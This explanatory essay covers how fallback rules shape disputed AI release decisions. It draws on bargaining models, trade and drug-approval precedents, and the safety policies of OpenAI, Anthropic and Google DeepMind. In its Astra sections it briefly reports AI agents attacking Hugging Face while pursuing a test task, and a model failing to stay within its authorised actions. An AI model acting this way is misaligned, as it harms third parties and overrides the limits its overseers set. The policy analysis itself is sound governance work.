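Governments face the same difficulty in a recession, when conservatives might accept more public spending if they didn't expect liberals to block cuts later. In a 2010 version of the article, Dziuda and Loeper give a numerical example in which two parties want the same policy 64% of the time, yet hardly ever agree if they are patient enough. In the published article, they add that complete gridlock can occur between parties with arbitrarily similar preferences.

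Requiring more votes makes this worse, because the members who must agree are further apart and each defends the current setting harder. In Dziuda and Loeper's model, the problem disappears under simple majority, because the same middle member decides every time and can follow her present view without worrying about later vetoes. Their *Dynamic Pivotal Politics* (2018) also finds that parties become more polarised when conditions are more volatile. The abilities of AI models and the threats they pose can change within months, so this is a real argument against requiring six votes to adjust a hosted service. It is a weaker argument against a high threshold for releasing open weights, since members are right to worry about a decision that no later vote can reverse.

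Inefficient policies are sometimes easier to agree on. *Gridlock and Inefficient Policy Instruments* (2018) studies a related model in which having such a policy available can benefit every policy maker. One reason is that an inefficient policy is easier to repeal, so opponents worry less about being stuck with it. The safety researchers might accept full service more readily if it came with an irritating manual check on every program the model wrote, because the managers would be glad to end that arrangement.

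### What an expiry date repairs

Suppose full service is approved for one month at a time, and service reverts to restricted unless both sides renew it. The researchers can now accept full service in a quiet month without losing anything in the next ordinary month, so both sides vote for it in every quiet month. Compared with permanent restriction, the managers gain an average of 1.5 points a month and the researchers gain 0.5.

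Managers who already have full service would still oppose the change, because permanent full service is worth 2.25 points a month to them, although the researchers lose 3 points a month from it. An expiry clause is therefore easier to agree on before the service starts.

In their 2010 version, Dziuda and Loeper find that a fixed fallback raises the parties' combined welfare under fairly mild conditions, though they also construct an exception. They use the result to support "sunset clauses", which end a law on a set date unless legislators renew it. Britain's income tax works this way, because Parliament must renew it every year. Such clauses are unusual. Dziuda and Loeper suggest this is because a party wants its policy to become the next fallback, so it has no reason to offer an expiry date if the other party would accept the policy without one.

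What happens after expiry matters as much as the expiry date. If hosted access reverts to restricted service, the hospitals keep their record summaries while the panel argues. If it reverts to no service, any side that can tolerate a shutdown better than the others can threaten them with one. A short term can also discourage hospitals from training staff, as in the earlier example of a 60-day trial.

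### Deadlines and brinkmanship

The US tax cuts of 2001 had a ten-year limit. Congress extended them in December 2010, two weeks before they ran out. It made most of them permanent on January 1, 2013, a day after the extension had ended. Both times the deadline produced an agreement, but only after months in which families and companies could not know what they would owe.

Brinkmanship means putting pressure on the other side by creating a risk of an outcome that is bad for everybody. Herrera, Macé and Núñez (2025), in *Political Brinkmanship and Compromise*, find that such threats make agreement more likely, but can leave the two sides worse off on average. A 2023 version by Herrera and colleagues sets out the model in full:

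1. In each round, chance produces a deal that divides 2 points between two parties.
2. If both accept, the talks end. If either refuses, they get nothing that round.
3. With brinkmanship, each refusal also brings a small chance of a crisis that harms both parties and ends the talks.
4. If there is no crisis, a new deal arrives in the next round, which the parties value slightly less than the present one.

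Suppose they value a point next round at 99% of a point now, and a crisis would lose one party 0.2 points and the other 0.8. The formulas in the 2023 version then give these results:

| | No threat | 1% chance of crisis after each refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of agreement in each round | 10% | 15% |
| Chance that the talks end in a crisis | 0% | 5% |
| Average payoff of the party hurt less by a crisis | 0.91 | 1.02 |
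| Average payoff of the party hurt more | 0.91 | 0.72 |

The threat makes a deal 50% more likely in any round, but it lowers the two parties' average payoff from 0.91 to 0.87. The party that would suffer less from a crisis still gains, because the other accepts worse terms to avoid one. The less vulnerable party therefore has a reason to create the threat despite the overall loss.

In this model the average payoff depends only on λ, the chance of agreement in each round:

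average payoff = 1 − λ + λ²

The parties' average payoff is lowest when λ, the probability that they agree, is one half. Raising λ with a small threat makes them better off if they already agree more than half of the time, but worse off on average if they usually disagree. The model's results therefore count most strongly against imposing a do-or-die deadline on a badly deadlocked group, which is where people are most tempted to impose one.

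The model assumes that new deals arrive at random and that the chance of a crisis stays the same, so its percentages don't predict the effect of a real deadline. Herrera and colleagues illustrate the tactic with the Brexit talks and the US debt-limit disputes from 2011 to 2023. In 2019 the British Parliament rejected a withdrawal agreement three times, and the European Union extended the deadline. The debt-limit disputes ended without a default. These near misses don't show how large the risk was.

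The hospital model's clearance expires on the 30th. If the service would then shut down, the product managers have more to lose than the safety researchers, so the researchers can demand more by refusing to extend it. The hospitals would suffer most, although nobody on the panel represents them. If the service would instead continue in restricted form, refusing to extend the clearance is a weaker threat. Members are also under less pressure to agree, because in the bargaining model parties compromise more when a crisis would hurt more. A panel that can tolerate restricted service for some months should accept that agreement will take longer.

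### The same dispute under opposite defaults

Trade law offers a close comparison because governments disputed banana imports under two opposite default rules. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which governed world trade until the end of 1994, a report on a dispute took effect only if every member accepted it, so the losing government could block it. In 1993 and again in 1994, the European Community blocked reports against its rules on imported bananas.

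The World Trade Organization (WTO), which replaced GATT's institutions in 1995, reversed the default. It adopts a report within 60 days unless a party appeals or all members agree to reject it. Rejection now requires the agreement of 166 members, including the party that won the case, and it has never happened. In September 1997 the WTO adopted a ruling against the European Community's banana rules.

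The new default took away the loser's veto, but the Community and its opponents did not reach a final agreement until 2009. GATT was still useful under the old veto, because losing governments let many reports through. The people writing the reports knew the loser could block them, so they had a reason to look for conclusions it might accept. The veto probably had much of its effect on the content of the reports, which a count of blocked reports would miss.

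Every WTO member also has a veto over appointments to the organization's court of appeal, which needs three judges to hear a case. The United States blocked new appointments, and since December 2019 the court has had too few judges to work. A government that loses a case can now prevent the ruling from being adopted by appealing to a court that cannot hear it. The United States did this in January 2023 after losing disputes about its steel and aluminium tariffs. A release panel could make the same mistake if it let a failed vote lead to a safety review but required unanimity to choose the reviewers.

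### When deadlock hands the choice to one party

The EU's "no opinion" rule has repeatedly returned decisions about genetically modified crops to the European Commission. In February 2014, ministers from 19 of the 28 member countries opposed letting farmers grow a modified maize called 1507, five supported it and four abstained. The 19 did not have the weighted majority needed to reject it, so the decision went back to the Commission.

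This default gives national governments a reason to abstain, because a minister who expects deadlock can avoid angering farmers or environmental groups and let the Commission take the blame. In 2017 the Commission proposed ignoring abstentions in the appeal committee's count, which would have made deadlock less likely.

A party given the final decision may still put it off. The Commission had still not approved maize 1507 for farming in early 2017, when national representatives deadlocked on it again. By then the EU had partly got around the deadlock with a 2015 law that let countries keep genetically modified crops out of their own fields, which 17 countries and four regions used in the first year. Separate choices work for fields because each stays within one country, and they could work for hospitals that want different settings, but they don't work for open weights, which spread across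 borders immediately.

If the panel's default lets the developer decide after a deadlock, members may also use it to avoid responsibility for the decision. A product manager who privately doubts the model is safe could abstain, expecting the company to release it without her name on the decision. Publishing each vote with a short reason would make such abstentions less comfortable.

### Silence on mergers and medicines

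In the United States, an agency's failure to act has opposite effects on mergers and new medicines. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and then wait, usually 30 days. If the agencies ask for more information, the companies must supply it and normally wait another 30 days. Once the waiting period ends, they can complete the deal unless the government has persuaded a court to stop it. A new medicine stays off the market until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, however long that takes.

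The merger default saves the agencies a lot of work. In the 2022 fiscal year, companies reported about 3,150 deals, and the agencies asked for more information about 47 of them. If most deals are harmless, requiring a signed approval for each would delay thousands to catch a few harmful ones. The same reasoning would suit small updates to a hosted AI model better than the release of a much more capable model, because nobody has a long record of how often such releases are harmful.

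Mergers are hard to undo, however. The US government allowed Facebook to buy Instagram in 2012, sued to separate them in 2020 and lost in court in 2025. The default of letting mergers proceed reflects the number of harmless deals and American law's respect for private contracts, more than any belief that mistakes can be reversed.

Each default changes which side delay hurts. Drug companies lose sales while the FDA reviews an application, so since 1992 they have paid fees that let the agency hire more reviewers, and approval times fell by about half over the following decade. In merger cases, the antitrust agencies are short of time, and companies often promise to wait longer than the law requires so that the government will keep talking instead of suing at once. In both cases, the parties bargained over how long the fallback would last.

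These comparisons illustrate how defaults operate, but they can't isolate a default's effect. The WTO introduced appeals and firm timetables along with its new rule, and mergers differ from medicines in many ways. Oregon's safety net is stronger evidence because the school districts, the voters and the kind of decision stayed much the same.

### Writing a default for the release panel

The panel should choose its default before it knows which model the default will apply to. In *Flip a coin or vote*, Hoffmann and Renes (2016) tested the effect of timing in a laboratory. Groups of three decided whether to carry out a project that could earn or lose money for each member. Before the decision, participants chose between two of four decision rules: a majority vote, a rule that took account of how much each member stood to gain or lose, a coin toss, and no project at all.

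Participants who did not yet know their own stakes tended to choose the rules that produced more value for the group. Once they knew, those who would lose from the project chose "no project" whenever it was available, but preferred a rule that gave them some influence when the alternative was a coin toss. The experiment supports fixing the rule before members know their stakes. It also suggests that members who already know what they want may accept a fair vote more readily when neither side can be sure of the fallback. A coin toss would be a bad way to decide whether to release a model's weights, but an outside arbitrator whose ruling is hard to predict might also make members more willing to accept a vote.

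A fixed date or a failed vote should trigger the default, and no single member should be able to trigger it alone. If the panel cannot meet without all nine members, any one of them can impose the fallback by not attending. The blocked appointments at the WTO show that governments will use this kind of power, but the rest of the case for this rule rests on reasoning rather than evidence. An emergency is a reasonable exception. The head of security should be able to restrict a hosted service at once, provided the restriction lapses after a few days unless the panel confirms it.

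For hosted access, the fallback should expire into a moderate state such as restricted service. Dziuda and Loeper's model supports an expiry date, Oregon's experience supports a moderate state, and the brinkmanship model gives a reason to avoid a sudden shutdown. There is no moderate state between publishing weights and keeping them private, so for that decision the expiry date should only trigger a new vote, with the weights still unpublished.

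A default that delays a release should also specify the evidence the panel is waiting for, since delay does little good if nobody learns anything. In the hospital dispute, the order might read: "By June 1, an outside team will try to make the model write code that breaks into a copy of a hospital network, and will report how often it succeeds." The order should also specify who pays and what happens if the report is late. There is a precedent in US merger law, where the second waiting period normally starts only after the companies have supplied what the agencies asked for. If the developer withholds access from the testers, the countdown should pause. If the researchers who requested the test never arrange it, the delay should end and the panel should vote on the evidence it has. Ali and colleagues' model supports informing the panel better, but only argument supports these penalties for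 lateness.

Repeated proposals need limits too. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (2022) shows that a proposer who can keep adapting proposals to the prevailing default gains dictatorial power under conditions that the paper describes as common. Suppose three members each have 3 hours a day on the developer's test computers, any two can pass a proposal, and the members other than the chair look only one step ahead. The chair proposes 5 hours for herself, 4 for the second member and none for the third, and the second member votes with her. She then proposes 8 for herself, none for the second and 1 for the third, and the third member votes with her. This would not work if the panel were voting only on the scale of access, because no majority would leave 5 on that scale once the panel had reached it. The danger comes from bundling access with other benefits, so each proposal should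 deal with one subject.

A strict limit on repeated delays would be riskier. Until 1962, an American company could sell a new medicine 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. When a company applied in September 1960 to sell the sedative thalidomide, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey repeatedly found the application incomplete, and each time the 60 days restarted. By the time the company withdrew it in March 1962, doctors had linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad. A limit of two extensions would probably have put thalidomide on sale in 1961. Congress changed the default later in 1962, and new medicines have needed the FDA's approval since then.

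Kelsey could say what was missing at each delay, including evidence about nerve damage. The panel could require the same by allowing another delay only if a member identifies a new test or a new fact, and by requiring more votes for each further delay. If the panel is still undecided after the second delay, it could send the dispute to an outside arbitrator. Automatic release at that point would give managers a reason to wait, and an automatic ban would give researchers the same incentive.

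## What AI developers and governments do when a release is disputed

AI developers mostly don't require a panel to agree on a release. In their published policies, specialists give advice and one or two executives decide. If the panel had been advising OpenAI when it split four, three and two, the chief executive could have chosen any of the three options. Governments mostly leave the decision to developers unless an official steps in.

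### OpenAI's chain of decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's policy on severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches "High" in any of them needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

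A release goes through four steps:

1. Staff test the model and report on its abilities and the planned safeguards.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, reviews the reports. It can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or recommend stronger safeguards or a different form of release.
3. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can accept any risk that remains.
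4. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

None of these steps depends on consensus. If the advisory group is divided, its chair decides on its behalf. If the group advises against release, the chief executive can overrule it. The chief executive can also decide without the group. OpenAI says the group cannot "filibuster" (block a decision by prolonging the discussion).

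Inaction has a different effect at each level. If the advisory group never reports, the chief executive may still release the model. If the chief executive never decides, the model stays unreleased because nobody else approves releases. If the board does nothing, the chief executive's decision stands. The framework names a final decision-maker but has no default for failed consensus. It also has no rule for a board that splits over reversing a release, though a failed motion to reverse would normally leave the release in place.

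The board's formal power to overrule the chief executive may be hard to use. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he was back within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. That dispute was not about a particular release, and the board has since changed, but the episode is a reason not to rely on this power as a check.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. Under the framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds measures that reduce the risk enough. Disagreement about a release does not trigger this rule. Someone still has to judge whether the risk is acceptable, and OpenAI refers readers to its Preparedness Framework for details of who does so.

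OpenAI does have a cautious default for disputes over whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. It has treated models as having crossed one when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. If the panel's safety researcher and security engineer could not settle whether the model was able to break into hospital networks, this practice would favour the researcher. The practice settles only which safeguards the model needs, and the chief executive would still decide whether they were good enough.

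### Two decision-makers at Anthropic

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8 gives the final decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. Every three to six months, Anthropic's experts draft a Risk Report on its models, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment.

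Anthropic's policy does not specify whose decision stands if the chief executive wants to release a model and the officer does not. The officer's duties include approving deployment decisions, which suggests that the officer could block a release by withholding approval. But Anthropic does not call this a veto, and the policy does not specify whether the chief executive could override it.

Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with every release, so a dispute over a report might not affect a model it wants to launch before the next report is due. However, it must publish a separate analysis if it releases a significantly more capable model.

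A stricter rule applies when Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that its models add little danger because other companies' models already exist. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of Anthropic's directors, must then both explicitly approve the report. If either does not respond, the report is not approved. In ordinary cases, the chief executive and the officer only have to inform the two bodies promptly after deciding.

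Outside reviewers can criticise a release but can't block it. Anthropic's policy requires it to use at least one outside reviewer when a report covers a model able to automate AI research and leaves out information that outsiders would need to judge the risk. Anthropic asks the reviewer for public comments within 30 days. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review in other cases and must approve the choice of reviewer. The policy doesn't say what happens if the Trust approves nobody. A similar problem on a larger scale disabled the World Trade Organization's court of appeal, when appointments to it were blocked.

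The panel's dispute would fit poorly into this policy because none of the policy's four thresholds covers breaking into computer networks. Two cover chemical and biological weapons, one covers AI systems that might sabotage important work, and one covers automated research.

### Google DeepMind

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* comes closest to requiring a positive decision before release. Once a model reaches a "critical capability level", it can go on general release only after the appropriate governance body finds its safety case adequate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. If the body reaches no conclusion, the model should not go on general release. The framework does not specify how the body votes, how many members must agree or how long it may take.

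| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who recommends | Safety Advisory Group | Internal experts | Staff who prepare the safety case |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a designated person | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | A corporate governance body |
| Who else can block | The board, by reversing the decision | The board or the Trust, if the case depends heavily on marginal risk | Not stated |
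| If the deciders disagree | Does not arise, as one person decides | Not stated | Not stated |
| If the deciders do nothing | No release | Not stated for a single release | No general release |

Developers' safety policies are voluntary, and the companies can rewrite them. METR, a research group that tests AI models, compared these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, last updated in 2025. It lists conditions for halting development and arrangements for accountability among the features they share, but also stresses that each policy is different. A company can therefore have a rule for dangerous abilities without having one for what to do when a committee is divided.

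### The pause pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic once had a much firmer fallback. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the original policy of September 2023 as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk below acceptable levels. Anthropic had to stop work on a model if its safeguards were not ready, though it judged their readiness itself. Under the first version, it could loosen the restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as one caused by a reckless actor. From October 2024, it could also lower the required safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of ability without equivalent safeguards.

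On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced this with a policy that separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations alone, mainly because the overall danger depends on several developers. It argues that if a careful company stops and the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will determine how fast AI advances, and the careful company will no longer be able to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic says this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

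In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a policy institute, give the change qualified support. They think it is better for the company to be honest about its constraints than to leave in place a promise it won't follow in practice. They also like the new public reports and safety goals, although these still rely largely on Anthropic's account of itself. They worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

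Others saw a broken promise. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one critic recalls several years of conversations with Anthropic employees, none of whom said that the policy depended on other companies adopting something similar. The critic argues that if the policy had always been conditional, Anthropic could have written that into it. Anthropic did add a limited condition of this kind in 2024, but only in a footnote.

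Both sides have a point. Anthropic's argument is about what a pause would achieve, and it is strongest if rivals are close behind and careless. The critic questions whether anyone can rely on the next promise. A fallback is useful mainly because people know in advance that it will apply. If a company removes its fallback when it becomes hard to keep, employees, customers and rivals have less reason to plan around the replacement.

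Anthropic clarified in April that it can still pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, and it states in its policy that it would "strongly consider" pausing even where no commitment requires it. But a pause does not happen by default, because someone has to propose it and win the argument. Under the earlier pledge, work could normally continue only after someone had shown that the safeguards were adequate.

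### When a promise depends on rivals

Anthropic's current policy still includes some conditional promises to delay. Two of them apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace all of the company's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost or that come with a dramatic acceleration of AI progress.

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can argue strongly that the catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
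- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Anthropic's third commitment is to make a significant effort to match any safety measure that a competitor has introduced and that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. This does not necessarily mean a delay.

This leaves a large gap, because neither promise to delay applies if Anthropic has close rivals and one of them is careless. That is the case that worried Anthropic in the first place. The promises also don't apply when Anthropic knows too little about its rivals. Suppose it has four rivals, all of them careful, and an 80% chance of getting strong evidence about each one. If those chances are independent, it will have strong evidence about all four only 41% of the time. The other 59% of the time, Anthropic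 has no duty to delay even though all four rivals are careful. Anthropic concedes that it often won't know whether a scenario applies, and says it will use its best judgement.

OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. If nobody knows what rivals are doing, OpenAI's stricter requirements therefore stay in force, whereas Anthropic's promises to delay do not take effect.

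The difference matters less if a company can rewrite its policy whenever the policy becomes inconvenient. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. At OpenAI, policy changes go through the same advisory group and chief executive as releases do.

### GPT-6 Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI faced a difficult case under its rules. In July, its AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to complete a task in a test. Early results then suggested that a new model, Astra, might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both events as reasons to strengthen the company's safeguards throughout training.

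The Preparedness Framework already had a fallback for a Critical model, which was to "halt further development" until OpenAI had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On August 7 OpenAI paused internal work on Astra until the work met stricter security controls, and the affected work was still on hold on August 18, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. OpenAI had also delayed its largest planned training run of that type. By then it was rewriting the framework, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. She puts the overhead of the new monitoring at about 20% of computing power.

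On September 1, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold, and it released the model two days later. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

OpenAI released the system in two parts. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the standard version refuses advanced cybersecurity tasks, such as writing code that shows how to exploit a flaw. A small group of trusted testers got the stronger functions, and OpenAI planned to extend them to more people working on defence. OpenAI can still tighten or withdraw this arrangement, which is close to the restricted service that the panel considered for the hospitals.

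Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the restriction would also stop some agencies and businesses from doing legitimate work on their own security weaknesses at a time when AI-assisted attacks were increasing. OpenAI had argued in August that such models should help defenders find flaws before attackers do. Flaws stay open for longer if the trusted group is too small, but a member may leak or misuse the model's output if the group is too large.

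The framework's fallback worked in that OpenAI stopped work on a model it thought might be Critical before it was certain. The fallback was weak in that the halt was to last until OpenAI had specified a Critical standard, which OpenAI writes itself. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, says the company significantly strengthened Astra's protections. But OpenAI does not seem to have published a rewritten framework soon afterward, since its *Safety* page lists none among its posts from October 7 to November 9. Outsiders have therefore had trouble checking the release against a rule fixed beforehand.

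### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported on September 28 that the company had shelved the release. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. The decision defers Astra's release without ruling it out, and it applies only to that model. OpenAI published a safety document for a related model, GPT-6.1 Terra, on October 26, and it lists another, GPT-6.1 Sol, among its latest models. A product manager at OpenAI would have lost less from this delay than from a pause in all releases.

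The November post describes three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model can move from one stage to the next, so by default a model that has not passed its review stays at its current stage. The advisory group "may" review these decisions but does not have to. OpenAI can also withhold a model from the public while its staff continue to use it, and that internal use carries risks.

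OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced run of reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding good results. A company would then have to justify continuing a run already under way, whereas a status quo default would let it continue. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and says it is still working on a framework for these practices.

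No internal disagreement about either release is publicly documented. OpenAI is not known to have published the advisory group's recommendations, a vote, or an objection that the chief executive overruled. The delay to GPT-6.1 Astra could have followed an argument or unanimous agreement that the model was not ready. The two cases are evidence of how OpenAI acts when it is unsure about a model, but not of how it would act if its advisers opposed a release that its chief executive supported.

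### If the authority does nothing

The main Western laws on advanced AI models let developers release a model without official approval. The EU AI Act (2024) requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to notify the European Commission, assess serious risks and reduce them. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand information, impose fines and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but the model stays on the market if the Commission does nothing.

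California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, issue a report with each new advanced model and tell the state about serious incidents. It does not require state approval of the model. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties and takes effect in January 2027. The version that the legislature first passed, in June 2025, would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed the ban. Even with the ban, the developer would have judged the risk first, and a release would have gone ahead unless the state objected.

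Federal testing of AI models in the United States is voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic first signed agreements in 2024 that let a government institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test new models before release and send the developers its findings. The agreements give the institute no power to stop a release.

| Rule | What the developer must do | If the authority does nothing | What the authority can do later |
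|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notify the Commission, assess and reduce serious risks | The release goes ahead | Fine the developer, or require it to restrict or withdraw the model |
| California | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on models and incidents | The release goes ahead | Seek civil penalties in court |
| New York, from 2027 | Similar to California | The release goes ahead | Seek civil penalties in court |
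| Voluntary federal testing | Nothing compulsory | The release goes ahead | Advise the developer |

All four resemble the American rule for mergers more than the rule for medicines, but they are weaker than the merger rule because they impose no waiting period. These powers suit hosted access reasonably well, because an official who notices a problem in the second week can still have the service closed, as the suspension of Fable 5 showed. For open weights, using them after release is too late.

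California's law could make a company's own default binding, because it requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes, with penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. OpenAI has named its Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under the law. OpenAI's statement that it does not deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high could therefore have legal force, although the state would have to show that the risk was too high by OpenAI's own standard. Anthropic keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and deals with California's requirements in separate documents. The law thus gives companies a reason to keep the promises in the legal document vague and to put ambitious ones elsewhere.

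In Britain, Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has asked for stronger powers. *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in the country's approach to AI, including the lack of evidence of safety before release, a power to stop, and stronger safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse. Treating irreversible releases separately would let a government require approval for open weights while leaving hosted services under the present default.

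### Boards whose votes bind the company

Some researchers would rather change who decides inside the company. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to Design an AI Ethics Board*, consider what responsibilities, legal form, members, decision process and resources such a board should have, and whether its decisions should bind the company. An advisory board depends on a chief executive who is willing to listen, but a board with binding votes can stop a release even if the chief executive disagrees.

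Meta's Oversight Board is a partial precedent for binding votes. Since 2020 this outside board has ruled on whether Meta should remove or restore individual posts. Meta has agreed to carry out those rulings, but the board's broader policy recommendations are not binding. A decision about one post is easy to state and usually easy to reverse, so the precedent supports binding votes on the settings of a hosted service more than binding votes on publishing weights.

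Two companies could both advertise an ethics board with binding votes and get opposite results from a tie, because their defaults differ. If the board must approve a release, a tie prevents it, but if the board can only stop a release, a tie allows it. OpenAI's directors can only reverse the chief executive's decisions. Anthropic's board and Trust must give their approval, but only when the argument from marginal risk is important.

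The choice of members can cause trouble before any vote. In 2019 Google announced an outside AI advisory council with no binding powers, then dissolved it about a week later after employees protested against one of its members.

### A veto for safety staff

A simpler proposal is to let the head of safety block a release. Safety staff often know the test results best, and their bonuses need not depend on sales. At present, OpenAI's chief executive can overrule them, and the board may never hear the full argument. A head of safety with a veto would not have to persuade someone who is under pressure to launch.

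One objection is that a single cautious person would block too many good releases, as the earlier comparison of vetoes with majority votes showed. Another is that the public can hold a chief executive to account for releasing a model that causes harm, but few people will know whom to ask about a useful model that never appears.

The hardest objection to answer is that giving a safety officer a veto changes who is appointed to the job. Suppose a company considers 100 releases, and the chief executive would stop 20 of them if she knew all the facts. She can appoint a strict safety officer, who would object to those 20 and 20 others, or a lenient one, who would object to only 10 of the 20.

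- If the officer only gives advice, the chief executive has good reason to appoint the strict one. She hears 40 warnings, ignores half and stops the 20 releases that she thinks are dangerous.
- If the officer has a veto, the strict one would stop 40 releases, twice as many as she wants. She appoints the lenient one, who stops 10. Nobody warns her about the other 10 dangerous releases, so they go ahead.

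In this example, giving the safety officer more power leads the company to release more dangerous models. The numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the effect at AI companies. The effect would be weaker if the chief executive cared a lot about her company's reputation for safety, or if strict candidates refused a job without real power. But the incentive is plausible, and current rules do little to counter it. At OpenAI, leadership appoints the advisory group and its chair, and members serve one-year terms that leadership may renew. Anthropic's policy does not say who appoints the Responsible Scaling Officer.

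Someone other than the chief executive could appoint the officer, for a fixed term and with protection against dismissal. Anthropic already does something similar for outside reviewers, whom the Trust must approve. But whoever appoints the officer would influence every release, so the company's leaders would care more about who sits on the appointing body.

A limited veto would give the chief executive less to gain from appointing an officer who would never use it. The officer could be allowed to delay a release for 30 days, provided she named the test she wanted done in that time. A strict officer could then force a proper look at the evidence but could not block the release for long. For open weights, the release could also require a separate vote by the board after the delay.
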